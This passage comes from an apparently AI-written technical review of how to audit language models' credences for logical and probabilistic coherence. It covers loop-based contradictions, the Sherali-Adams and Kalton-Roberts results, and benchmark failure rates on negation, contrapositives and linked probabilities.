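Applying the checks to compound propositions exposes the problem. AndOr requires a credence of 1 in "A or B", so And requires at least 0.5 for "(A or B) and C". But that proposition is equivalent to "(A and C) or (B and C)", for which Or allows at most 0 + 0 = 0. Any answer the model gives will violate one of these limits by at least 0.25. The auditor doesn't need to ask the extra questions, because the linear program finds the contradiction in the original six answers.

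The example doesn't depend on credences of exactly zero. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to rain in each of Boston, New York and Philadelphia, 0.45 to rain in both Boston and New York, 0.45 to rain in both New York and Philadelphia, and 0.2 to rain in both Boston and Philadelphia. The probability that it rains in exactly one of Boston and New York is then 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.1, and the same holds for New York and Philadelphia. Boston and Philadelphia can differ only if New York differs from one of them, so the probability that they differ is at most 0.2, but the model's answers imply 0.6. A bettor can guarantee 0.05 per unit staked with bets on four of the six answers: rain in New York and the three conjunctions.

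In both examples, the contradiction arises only because the pairs form a loop. If the model had given credences for only two of the three conjunctions, for example "A and B" and "B and C", its answers would have been coherent, because A and C could happen together half the time and B alone the other half. *MAP estimation via agreement on (hyper)trees* uses the three-event case in a related problem, finding the most likely combination of truth values. It shows that pairwise conditions are enough when the pairs form a tree, a network without loops. One can then build a distribution by drawing the first event, drawing each neighbour with the probability that their pair implies, and continuing outwards. In a loop, the last pair may conflict with the earlier ones.

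Loops are a good use of the query budget because they can reveal contradictions that no pairwise check can. A tree contains at most 999 of the 499,500 pairs among a thousand propositions, and every further conjunction closes a loop. The auditor can test loops with small groups of questions, and a triangle takes only six. Andrews and Sarkar also found more incoherence when their questions tied events together.

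With more events, pairwise checks can miss larger inconsistencies. If six events each get 0.5 and every conjunction of two gets 0, every pair passes, but the nearest coherent credences are 1/9 away. This distance rises towards 0.134 as the number of events grows. With very many events of probability x, the conjunctions must have an average probability of at least about x², so the best compromise lowers each 0.5 to x and raises each 0 to x². The two changes are equal, at about 0.134, when x is about 0.366.

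### Checking larger groups

Dragonevskiy arranges such tests in a hierarchy. At level k, a bettor may combine bets on at most k related propositions, and the measure is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee this way. The measure never decreases as k grows, because every bet allowed at one level is allowed at the next. Once k reaches the total number of propositions, it equals the full linear-program measure.

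In the three-event example, the increase comes only when all six answers are checked together. Any five of them are coherent, because without one of the conjunctions there is no loop, and without the credence in A, A could have probability zero. The measure is therefore zero for every k up to five and 1/12 at six.

For a fixed group size k, the number of groups to check grows only as a power of the number of propositions, so checking them all takes polynomial time, whereas testing full coherence is NP-complete. Polynomial time can still be far too long, since a thousand answers form about 41 billion groups of four and 1.4 quadrillion groups of six. Dragonevskiy avoids most of this work by considering only groups that match a rule of inference, such as a conjunction with its parts, but the auditor will then find only the kinds of contradiction those rules cover.

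Researchers in optimisation studied this hierarchy long before anyone applied it to language models. Each row of the truth table is a point in a space with one dimension per proposition. Coherent credences are weighted averages of these points, so together they fill a flat-sided solid called the *marginal polytope*. For large problems this solid has too many sides to list, so researchers replace it with a simpler one that contains it, called a relaxation. *Convergence Rates of Smooth Message Passing with Rounding in Entropy-Regularized MAP Inference* (2019) describes the standard sequence of relaxations, which Sherali and Adams introduced in 1990. The simplest requires probabilities for pairs of variables to agree on the variables they share. Later ones require the same for groups of three, four and so on. Each relaxation lies inside the one before, and the last equals the marginal polytope.

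The three-event answers lie inside the pairwise solid but outside the next solid in the sequence, which for three events is the marginal polytope. The contradiction therefore appears at level three when levels are numbered by basic events, as they are here, but at level six when they are numbered by separate questions. Auditors who claim to have tested "all groups of three" should specify whether they mean events or questions.

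Passing small checks could still be good evidence about larger ones if models that learn one kind of coherence tend to learn the other. Dragonevskiy tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with a penalty for inconsistency on two-question checks, and predicted no improvement on three-question checks. As predicted, the average violation for conjunctions barely changed, going from 0.070 to 0.069. But transitivity (if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C) did improve in a second experiment, which also rewarded accuracy, with the average violation falling from 0.0036 to 0.0015. An auditor therefore can't rely on improvement on small checks carrying over to larger ones.

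### When local checks guarantee global coherence

A general result proved by Kalton and Roberts in 1983, which isn't limited to trees, uses small checks to bound the inconsistency across all events. Suppose a function assigns a number to every event, gives 0 to the impossible event, and satisfies the But check to within Δ for every pair of events that cannot both happen. Then some exactly additive function lies within KΔ of it on every event. The constant K doesn't depend on the number of events, so the errors can't build up without limit as they do along a chain.

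Kalton and Roberts showed that K is at most 44.5. Later work lowered this bound to 38.8, and *A New Bound for the Kalton-Roberts Constant* (Ho and Kania, 2026) lowered it to 18.70835. *Approximate modularity* (Gnacik, Guzik and Kania, 2020) proved that K is at least 3. *Approximate Modularity Revisited* (Feige, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2016) studied the version with the AndOr condition, where the constant is between 1 and 12.65.

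The idea behind the proof explains why the number of events doesn't matter. Let M be the largest error left after subtracting the best additive approximation. Suppose we take N events whose errors are all close to M, cut them into pieces, and reassemble the pieces into fewer events, say N/3. The original errors total almost NM, but the new ones total at most NM/3, because none can exceed M. The cuts and joins must account for the difference. Each changes the total by at most Δ, and their number is proportional to N, so N cancels out and M is at most a constant times Δ. The difficult part is finding events that can be reassembled in this way. The proofs do this with expander graphs, which are sparse networks in which every small group of points has many neighbours.

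For an auditor, the guarantee is weak at realistic tolerances. With Δ = 0.01, the nearest additive function could be up to 0.187 away, and it may give some events negative values or the certain event a value other than one. Correcting these defects to get a probability distribution at most triples the distance, to 0.56, but a bound that large is useless for credences between 0 and 1. To guarantee a probability distribution within 0.05, the auditor would need a tolerance of about 0.0009. The true constant may be much smaller, but nobody has proved that.

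A bigger difficulty is that the theorem requires testing every pair of events that exclude each other. The four return bins that Andrews and Sarkar used for a single day give only 25 such pairs, and their 14 questions cover them all, but the auditor doesn't need the theorem there because the linear program gives the exact distance. Three independent propositions have 3,025 such pairs, and five have more than 900 trillion. Feige and colleagues faced the same growth when they looked for functions that would raise the lower limit on the constant, because checking even one candidate on n outcomes takes about 2^(2n) equations. The three-event example is consistent with the theorem, since it passes the checks on A, B and C but fails some of the checks on their compounds.

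If a weaker guarantee is enough, a tester can sample pairs at random instead of checking them all. The classic example is the linearity test that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld published in 1993. A program that answers 0 or 1 to any string of n bits is linear if its answer to the sum of two strings always equals the sum of its answers to them, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. The tester draws two strings at random, adds them and checks the three answers. If the program differs from every linear function on at least a share δ of all strings, each trial fails with probability at least δ. So 299 trials, or 897 questions, have at least a 95% chance of catching a program with δ = 0.01, however long the strings are.

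This is called sublinear property testing, because the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of possible inputs. A pass supports only the conclusion that the program agrees with a linear function on most strings, and it may be wrong on the rest. The test also requires each of its three strings to be equally likely to be any string. The equivalent for credences would be to draw events at random from all possible compounds. With five propositions, a typical random compound is true in about 16 of the 32 rows of the truth table, and stating it in English could take a paragraph. Auditors ask about short compounds instead, and passing those doesn't guarantee consistency on most of the others.

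Feige and colleagues also showed that if a function is known to lie within Δ of an additive one, one can find an additive approximation using a number of questions proportional to the number of outcomes, n. The approximation's error may grow with the square root of n, and earlier work showed that no method using a polynomial number of questions can always do much better. An audit can't start from this result, because the result assumes that the model is close to coherent, which is what the audit is supposed to establish.

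All of these theorems also assume that each event has one value, however the auditor asks about it. Language models break this assumption. Dragonevskiy asked Qwen2.5-7B about the same propositions in a Russian yes/no format and an English true/false format, and the credences differed by about 0.13 on average. Andrews and Sarkar found that adding an irrelevant remark, such as a mention that the user had coffee that morning, made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent.

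Dragonevskiy gives a simple example of how training can make a model's credence in a claim depend on the style of the question. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts the claim and half from one who denies it, each with a recognisable style. A model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim a credence of, say, 0.6 when a question resembles the first author's style and 0.4 when it resembles the second's. Both answers correctly predict what the corresponding author would write. But a user's style is no evidence about whether the claim is true, and a bettor can profit by buying a bet on the claim from the model at 0.4 and selling it back at 0.6. More data or a larger model would not remove the difference, because training never compares the two answers.

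An auditor can restore a single function from questions to answers by fixing one wording and format for each question, but the result then applies only to that wording and format. The auditor can instead treat each wording as a separate proposition and connect the wordings with Paraphrase checks. The linear program can then find contradictions that involve several wordings, but using two wordings per question doubles the number of answers to collect.

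## On which relations do current models fail?

Models fail on negation in almost every study that tests it, but the failure rate depends heavily on the model, the wording and the form of the answer. Stronger models rarely contradict themselves after a simple rewording. They have more trouble with rules stated backwards and with probabilities that must add up.

Early benchmarks each tested a few relations. *ParaRel* (2021) used paraphrases because it defined consistency as making the same decision whenever the meaning is the same. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) used implications (a dog has a tail) and mutual exclusions (a dog is not a bird), since a system that believes something should also get its consequences right. *BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022) tested paraphrase, negation and three properties that suit only some tasks, such as symmetry (if one sentence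 means the same as another, the reverse is also true). RoBERTa-large, one of the models tested in *BECEL*, wrongly kept its answer after a negation in 84.2% of cases when judging whether two sentences were equivalent, but in only 5.9% when judging whether one followed from the other.

### Rewording a logic question

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) introduces CRTBench, a set of 350 question families. Each family has a base question and four rewordings, and the model must answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". One base question gives the rule "if it is raining, the ground is wet", adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version changes the rule to "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". The double negation asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. The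 negation flip asks whether the ground is not wet, which changes the right answer to "no".

GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five questions right in only 60.3% of families. The table gives the percentage of families in which each model answered the base question or the reworded one incorrectly.

| Rewording | Families | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, high reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini |
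|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrapositive | 290 | 27.6 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Double negation | 350 | 15.4 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Negation flip | 350 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Quantifier rewriting | 60 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 21.7 | 6.7 | 16.9 | 10.0 |
| De Morgan's laws | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passive voice | 300 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 0.3 |

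GPT-5.4-mini passed 98.7% of the passive-voice tests but only 72.4% of the contrapositive tests. It failed on contrapositives in 80 of its 139 inconsistent families. This model, at least, fails far more often when the logical form changes than when only the wording does.

The family score looks worse than the individual rates partly because a single error fails the whole family. A model that answered each question correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right in only 86% of families. The same name for a rewording can also refer to different kinds of question. In families about simple facts, such as whether cats are mammals, the "contrapositive" asks whether someone who claimed that cats are not mammals would be incorrect. That question puts a negation inside a reported claim, which is not a contrapositive in logic.

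Gu and Chen then raised GPT-5.4's reasoning setting from none to high. Its score rose from 50% to 94% on families with nested negation and from 84% to 98% on families with conditional fallacies. But it fell from 92% to 20% on families about quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some"), so the overall score stayed at 86.6%. Telling the models to think step by step made no difference to GPT-5.4's score and raised GPT-5.4-mini's by only 1.4 points.

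GPT-5.4's consistency on quantifiers dropped sharply with high reasoning because the model wrongly abstained. It answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, all incorrectly, compared with 5 without reasoning. CRTBench counts a family as consistent only if all five answers are correct, so a model that wrongly abstained on all five questions would fail even though its answers agreed with one another.

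At most five families consisted entirely of abstentions. Of the 119 abstentions, 114 were on the base question, the double negation, the negation flip or the quantifier rewriting, and only five were on the remaining question of a family. All 40 failing families contained at least one abstention, so at least 35 mixed abstentions with definite answers. These answers conflict, because the same premises can't both settle a question and leave it open. But the conflict is milder than one between "yes" and "no", so an audit should count the two separately.

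### Judging several statements together

Older test sets have become too easy. GPT-5 and Grok-4-fast, both released in 2025, score above 95% on BeliefBank and similar collections, according to *LogiConBench* (2026), a benchmark built to replace them. Most of these older sets use few rules and short chains of reasoning. BeliefBank has only two kinds of rule and single-step chains.

LogiConBench generates its questions from a graph of propositions. The program starts with a proposition p, adds "not p", "p and q" and "p or q", and links them by implication or contradiction. It then expands each new proposition in the same way. For each test, it picks two to five propositions that lie within six steps of one another and follows the links between them to find which combinations of true and false are possible. It also translates the propositions into English.

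The limit of six steps matters when choosing relations to test because propositions that are far apart in the graph constrain each other only weakly. Often they can be true or false in any combination, so there is no contradiction to find.

In the first task, a model sees the statements, each with a truth value, and decides whether the list contains a contradiction. Guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy across 14 models fell from 66.9% with two statements to 59.6% with five. Without worked examples in the prompt, Grok-4-fast fell from 94.4% to 85.9%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 73.9% to 64.0%, and GPT-5 from 90.1% to 87.5%. Some models barely distinguished consistent lists from contradictory ones. With five statements, Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted almost every list, so it was right on 95.1% of the consistent lists but only 2.4% of the contradictory ones.

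In the second task, the model must list every possible combination of truth values. GPT-5 did best when the prompt contained worked examples with their reasoning, and was then completely right on 41.3% of tests with two statements, 50.5% with three, 29.9% with four and 15.5% with five. Its average of 34% is the highest that *LogiConBench* reports for any model. Some of the decline would occur even if the model judged each combination equally well, because two statements have four combinations to consider, five have 32, and a single omission fails the test.

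Both tasks put all the statements into one prompt, so they measure whether a model can recognise a contradiction between them. A consistency audit instead measures whether the model's own separate answers contradict each other. A model could do badly on these tasks and still answer consistently. But a model that can't recognise a contradiction among five statements is unlikely to be much help in repairing its own answers.

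### Negation in open questions

A yes/no question about a negated statement is an easy form of the negation test. GPT-5.4 failed it in only 1.4% of CRTBench families. Newer models do much worse when they have to produce their own answer.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., 2026) tested eight models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" Any city other than Madrid would be a correct answer to the second question. When the models answered the first question correctly, they repeated that answer to the second in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. OpenAI's recent GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52.0% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. When models did change their answer, they nearly always chose something of the right kind, such as another city.

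The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. To find out why, Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of four of these models. They found that a negation weakens the components that retrieve the original answer and strengthens others that favour a different answer of the same kind. If the original answer has strong enough support, the model still gives it. An auditor who tested negation only on facts the model was unsure of would therefore miss many of these failures.

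Few people ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", and some readers would read the "not" as a typo. The rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often ordinary users encounter the problem, though they are better evidence that success on yes/no negation doesn't carry over to open questions.

### Two ways of writing "not"

Models' answers can depend more on how a negation is worded than on its logic. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must", such as whether someone who must be at a party will probably be there. They negated the questions in two ways, "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?", and used similar pairs for "valid". Where possible, they turned off the models' written reasoning.

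Taken literally, "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?" mean the same thing. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 78.5% right with the first wording and 17.5% with the second, and Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 78.1% to 20.8%. Sonnet answered "yes" to 23.5% of questions with the first wording and 84.5% with the second. This is probably because English speakers often use "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, as Hasan and colleagues point out, so a "yes" may reflect a sensible reading of the question. Auditors can avoid the problem by writing "incorrect" or "false".

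Names and settings affected accuracy far less. When the event in the question changed, for instance from a party to a meeting, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points. For 23 of the 29 models, replacing the letters X and Y with names from any of seven nationality groups changed accuracy by at most 4.7 points.

Many of the failures in this study came from a fixed preference for one answer. Hasan and colleagues measured accuracy separately on questions where "yes" was right and on questions where "no" was right, and used the lower of the two as the model's score. Twenty of the 29 models did no better than random guessing on that measure. DeepSeek-R1-32B answered "yes" to 98.3% of the negated questions in both wordings.

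A model that always answers "yes" fails negation checks but passes paraphrase and contrapositive checks. A model that often fails on negation but rarely on paraphrase may therefore have a habit of agreeing rather than any special difficulty with negation.

The direction of the error helps to identify a habit of answering "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. Imel and Qi examined 2,304 cases from a simulated social network whose agents, all run by Qwen3-4B, report how likely a claim is. The model's probabilities for a claim and its opposite summed to 1.18 on average, as they would if it tended to agree with whichever version it saw. In the test by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B erred in the other direction, often answering "no" to both of two opposite questions. An auditor who records only the size of the error can't tell these two cases apart.

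Rewording and reordering still cause many failures in weaker models. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested models on small sets of rules containing negations. Reordering the rules doesn't change the logic, but three open models, including Llama3-8B, changed their answer across four orders in 54% to 67% of 160 groups, compared with 0% to 15% for the frontier models. Moving the same logic from a story about alarm sensors to one about audits changed the open models' answers in 23% to 41% of 32 groups. An auditor can expect few failures from tests like these on a strong model.

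### Implication and exclusion in the next word

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 base models, which predict text and have had no further training as assistants, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The researchers convert the probability that a model gives each possible next word into a credence that the word is a valid continuation. More than one word can be valid, as "dog" and "mammal" both are after "A golden retriever is a". The researchers then calculate the probability that a logical condition holds, treating the credences as independent.

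An implication between two statements fails only when the first is true and the second is false. If a model's credences in them are p₁ and p₂, the probability that the implication holds is 1 − p₁(1 − p₂). The model passes an example if this probability exceeds 0.75, its value when both credences are one half. For negation and mutual exclusion, exactly one of the two statements should be true, so the model passes if one credence is above one half and the other is below.

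The models passed only 16% to 23% of the negation tests and 9% to 32% of tests on places, such as whether Paris is in France or in Germany. More surprisingly, larger models did worse on implication. The smallest Gemma-3 model passed 79.7% of the implication tests and the largest 45.2%. On transitivity, where two facts together imply a third, the pass rate fell from 81.0% to 40.4%. Larger Llama and Qwen models also tended to do worse.

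This decline is weak evidence that larger models are less consistent. Richardson and colleagues found that the larger Gemma models increasingly favoured the specific word ("dog") over the general one ("mammal"). People describing a golden retriever probably write "dog" more often too, so a model that predicts text well should favour "dog" even if it classifies dogs as mammals. The researchers adjust for the number of plausible next words, but both words follow the same opening, so the adjustment can't change which word scores higher.

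Small models can also pass by giving low credences to both statements. If a model assigns 0.10 to the specific statement and 0.05 to the general one, the formula gives 0.905, which passes comfortably. Yet these credences fail the Consequence check, because the general statement should be at least as likely as the specific one. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

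Further evidence suggests that size alone does not make models consistent. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay the same as its input grows longer. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Additional training on code and mathematics did help, but the models with that training made more logical errors of other kinds.

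### Probabilities of linked events

Andrews and Sarkar's stock-return experiments test whether a model's probabilities add up, using 365,100 answers from 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 14 events for a single day, the average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, was the most coherent of the 15, ahead of several newer and more capable models.

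Andrews and Sarkar then tested whether questions with closer logical connections reveal more incoherence. They compared sets of eight events each to keep the number of questions constant. In the two-stock version, each set contained the four possible ranges for stock A's return and four joint events, such as A landing in its lowest range while B lands in its highest.

In a linked set, the four joint events share one range for A and cover every range for B, so their probabilities must add up to the probability of A's range. In a dispersed set, each joint event uses a different range for A, and its probability only needs to be no higher than the probability that A falls in that range.

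Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.34 to one range for A, and 0.07, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.07 to the joint events that make it up. The joint probabilities add up to 0.38, which is 0.04 more than the probability of the range. If the model's other answers are consistent, a linked set detects the error, with a guaranteed profit of 0.04/5, or 0.008. No dispersed set would detect it, because each joint probability is well below 0.34.

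Linked sets revealed errors that dispersed sets missed. Their average profit was 0.00097 higher for two stocks and 0.0021 higher for two days. The two-day difference is as large as GPT-OSS-120B's average profit on the 14 one-day events. In the two-stock test, both designs use the same 16 joint events equally often, so harder questions can't explain the difference there.

Showing GPT-OSS-120B the past returns of two stocks also made its forecasts less coherent, even for events about only one of the stocks. Forecasts for a single day two, five or ten years ahead had average profits of 0.007 to 0.008, between three and four times the average for next-day forecasts.

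Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the person asking, and most of the notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent. The worst were a note saying the person felt optimistic and one saying they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Even a mention that the person's phone battery was at 70% had an effect. The largest increases in incoherence were about tenfold.

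A small shift towards the number in the note would be enough to explain an increase of that size. Suppose every answer moves a twentieth of the way towards 0.7. The probabilities of the four ranges, which should sum to 1, would then sum to 0.95 + 4 × 0.035 = 1.09. A bettor who sold a quarter of a unit of each would be guaranteed a profit of 0.0225 per unit staked, about ten times the usual. Andrews and Sarkar did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the remarks without numbers.

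Useful information had mixed effects on coherence. A summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the forecasts more coherent, but instructions to count those frequencies and adjust them by judgement made them less coherent, as did a news headline about the company. Little of the incoherence was due to randomness, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs.

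The incoherence almost disappeared when one query included all 14 events, leaving about as much as rounding to four decimal places would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced it, but pairing events where neither contained the other increased it. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently give coherent probabilities when the related events are in the same query. It probably fails in separate sessions because it doesn't work out the probabilities it would give those other events.

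*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) also compares separate chats with a single chat, using paraphrased, nested and complementary questions about future events. In its wider tests, models generally broke Bayes' rule when updating on new evidence, but did much better when they could reason at length and run code.

### Failures behind a low median

A single figure for all relations can hide serious failures on one of them. Dragonevskiy tested four open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 600 groups of related propositions, and decided in advance to call the problem negligible if the median guaranteed profit was below 0.05 in every model. All four medians were below 0.05. The table compares them with the results for negation alone and for the same question in the Russian and English formats described earlier.

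| Model | Median, main relations pooled | Median, negation in Russian | Median, negation in English | Mean profit between formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.472 | 0.165 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.177 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.038 | 0.105 | 0.064 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.052 | 0.117 | 0.070 |

A bettor can make a profit of at most 0.5 on a negation pair, which happens when the model gives both statements a probability of 1 or both a probability of 0. The profit against the smallest model in Russian was 0.472, close to that limit, so in a typical pair the model gave a statement and its negation nearly the same probability, close to either 0 or 1.

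The pooled median did not show this because it also covered paraphrases, conjunctions and transitivity. A model that gives every statement a probability of 1 passes all of those tests, and if more than half of the groups pass, the median is near zero no matter how badly the rest fail. Dragonevskiy made the breakdown only after seeing that the pooled result was low, so the breakdown is weaker evidence than a planned test.

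Failures also depended on the subject. For Qwen2.5-7B, the median profit on negation and paraphrase was zero for capital cities and for who is older than whom, but 0.428 for mountain heights and 0.482 for river lengths. Dragonevskiy concludes that the model contradicts itself on facts it is uncertain about.

Yoon and colleagues found the opposite in open questions, where models were more likely to repeat an answer after a negation if they were confident in it. The form of the answer may explain the difference. In a true/false question, a model that knows a fact can be nearly certain that the statement is true and that its negation is false, so the two credences sum to about one. In an open question, the model has to produce a different answer after the negation, and strong knowledge of the original answer makes that harder. Negation tests should therefore cover both well-known and uncertain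 facts.

The near-zero medians of the two larger Qwen models don't show good judgement either. In a later check, Dragonevskiy found that both gave near-certain answers to almost everything, even questions about invented people and things, where the probability should be close to one half. SmolLM3-3B was more sensible, with more confidence about real facts than about invented ones.

### Does any ranking hold across models?

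The table lists failure rates from these studies. The last column gives each study's definition of a failure, and the definitions differ too much for the rates to be comparable across studies.

| Relation | Model | Failure rate | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, open question | GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | Repeats its original answer (Yoon and colleagues) |
| Negation, open question | Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | Same |
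| Negation, "incorrect" or "invalid" | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.5% | Wrong answer (Hasan and colleagues) |
| Negation, "not correct" or "not valid" | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | Same |
| Negation, yes/no | GPT-5.4 | 1.4% | Wrong on the base or reworded question (Gu and Chen) |
| Contrapositive | GPT-5.4-mini | 27.6% | Same |
| Contrapositive | o4-mini | 1.4% | Same |
| Quantifier rewriting | GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 21.7% | Same |
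| Passive voice | GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | Same |
| Negation, next word | Gemma-3-12B | 80.8% | Condition no likelier than with credences of one half (Richardson and colleagues) |
| Implication, next word | Gemma-3-12B | 54.8% | Same |
| Order of rules | Three open models | 54–67% | Answer changes across four orders (*Not What You Meant*) |
| Order of rules | Frontier models | 0–15% | Same |
| Change of question format | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | Guaranteed profit above 0.25 (Dragonevskiy) |
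| 14 one-day events | GPT-OSS-120B | 6% | Guaranteed profit of at least 0.01 (Andrews and Sarkar) |

Comparisons within one study are safer, and they show only partial agreement between models on which relation is worst. On CRTBench, quantifier rewriting was worst for GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but contrapositives were worst for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. For Gemini, even the passive voice caused more failures than contrapositives. The quantifier results come from only 60 families, so o4-mini's 10% failure rate represents six failures.

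The 12 base models tested by Richardson and colleagues agree more closely, as all of them did worse on negation and places than on the other three relations. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which is easier to satisfy for some relations than for others. Credences drawn at random between 0 and 1 would pass about 50% of negation tests, 60% of implication tests and 66% of transitivity tests. But the real models passed fewer than a quarter of the negation tests, so the scoring can't fully explain the gap.

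Even for a single relation, which model does better can change with the format. In Dragonevskiy's tests, Qwen2.5-3B did worse than Qwen2.5-7B on negation in Russian but much better in English.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the newest models in any of these comparisons, passed nearly all of Potash's simple checks but still broke the law of total probability. This fits the saturation of the older yes/no benchmarks and suggests that auditors of strong models should run fewer simple checks and test more conditions that relate several answers to each other. Negation is the exception, because Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which are also recent, still failed often when the negated question was an open one.

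An auditor can't apply one model's ranking of relations by failure rate to another model. Negation belongs in any first round of testing, with several wordings and both open-ended and yes/no questions. For the other relations, a small trial on the model being audited is a better guide than published failure rates.

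## Does failing one relation predict other errors?

A failure rate shows how often a model's answers contradict each other in one particular way. It doesn't show whether models that fail more often also make worse forecasts or fail on other relations. An auditor needs to know both if they treat contradictions as a warning of errors that nobody can check yet.

### Contradictions and forecasting errors

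Paleka and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, measuring accuracy as well as consistency for their ten checks. To measure accuracy, they needed questions with known outcomes, so they collected 242 from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. They also used 1,000 of the questions that a language model wrote from news articles. The answer to most questions based on a reported event would be "yes", so the language model also wrote variants with the names changed. All the outcomes became known in mid-2024, after the tested models' training data ended.

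For each check, the researchers built 200 tuples from the website questions and 300 from the news questions. They tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini and three sizes of Llama 3.1. Most models answered both directly and after written reasoning, for a total of 15 forecasters.

Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, for which lower is better. They left out forecasters that scored worse than always answering 50%, because including them would have made the link between accuracy and consistency look stronger. That left 14 forecasters for the website questions and 12 for the news questions.

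For each check, the table shows how often o1-mini violated it and the correlation between the forecasters' average violation size and their Brier scores. A correlation near 1 means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate, almost in proportion. All the figures use the arbitrage metric.

| Check | Website questions: o1-mini failure rate | Website questions: correlation with error | News questions: o1-mini failure rate | News questions: correlation with error |
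|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 0.60 | 52% | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 0.57 | 53% | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 0.51 | 18% | 0.21 |
| AndOr | 65% | 0.20 | 57% | 0.02 |
| And | 24% | 0.68 | 23% | 0.54 |
| Or | 48% | 0.14 | 48% | −0.24 |
| But | 60% | 0.20 | 63% | 0.63 |
| Cond | 41% | 0.92 | 66% | 0.71 |
| CondCond | 30% | 0.78 | 54% | 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | 47% | 0.20 | 45% | −0.11 |

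On the website questions, o1-mini violated AndOr more than any other check, but AndOr's correlation with forecasting error was 0.20. It violated Cond much less often, though Cond's correlation was 0.92. Across the ten checks, the rank correlation between how often o1-mini failed a check and how well that check predicted forecasting error was about −0.5 on the website questions and about 0.4 on the news questions. With only ten checks, neither figure is clearly different from zero, so o1-mini's failure rates can't be used to tell which checks predict accuracy.

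A consistency check can predict which forecasters are accurate only if some violate it more than others. If they all violate it equally badly, it can't distinguish them, however high the failure rate.

The correlations for And, Cond and CondCond are above 0.5 on both sets of questions and with both of Paleka and colleagues' metrics. Those for AndOr and Or never exceed 0.25. The correlations for other checks vary more. On the website questions, the correlation for ExpEvidence is 0.20 with the arbitrage metric and 0.77 with the frequentist metric, while the correlation for But is 0.20 with the arbitrage metric and 0.67 with the frequentist metric. This may be because the arbitrage metric gives so much weight to answers near 0 and 1 that a few extreme tuples dominate a forecaster's average.

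Cond and CondCond may predict accuracy well because they also penalise uninformative answers. A forecaster that always answers 50% fails only these two checks and But, and these three correlate most strongly with accuracy on the news questions. A forecaster that stays too close to 50% would therefore tend to do badly on both these checks and the Brier score. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

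On the news questions, GPT-4o mini violated But, Cond and CondCond more often than o1-mini did, and the other seven checks less often. It failed Cond 88% of the time, against 66% for o1-mini, but failed Negation 43% of the time, against 52%. An auditor's ranking of the two models by failure rate would therefore depend on whether the audit used Cond or Negation. By the average size of the violations, however, GPT-4o mini was worse only on CondCond.

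### Chance and general ability

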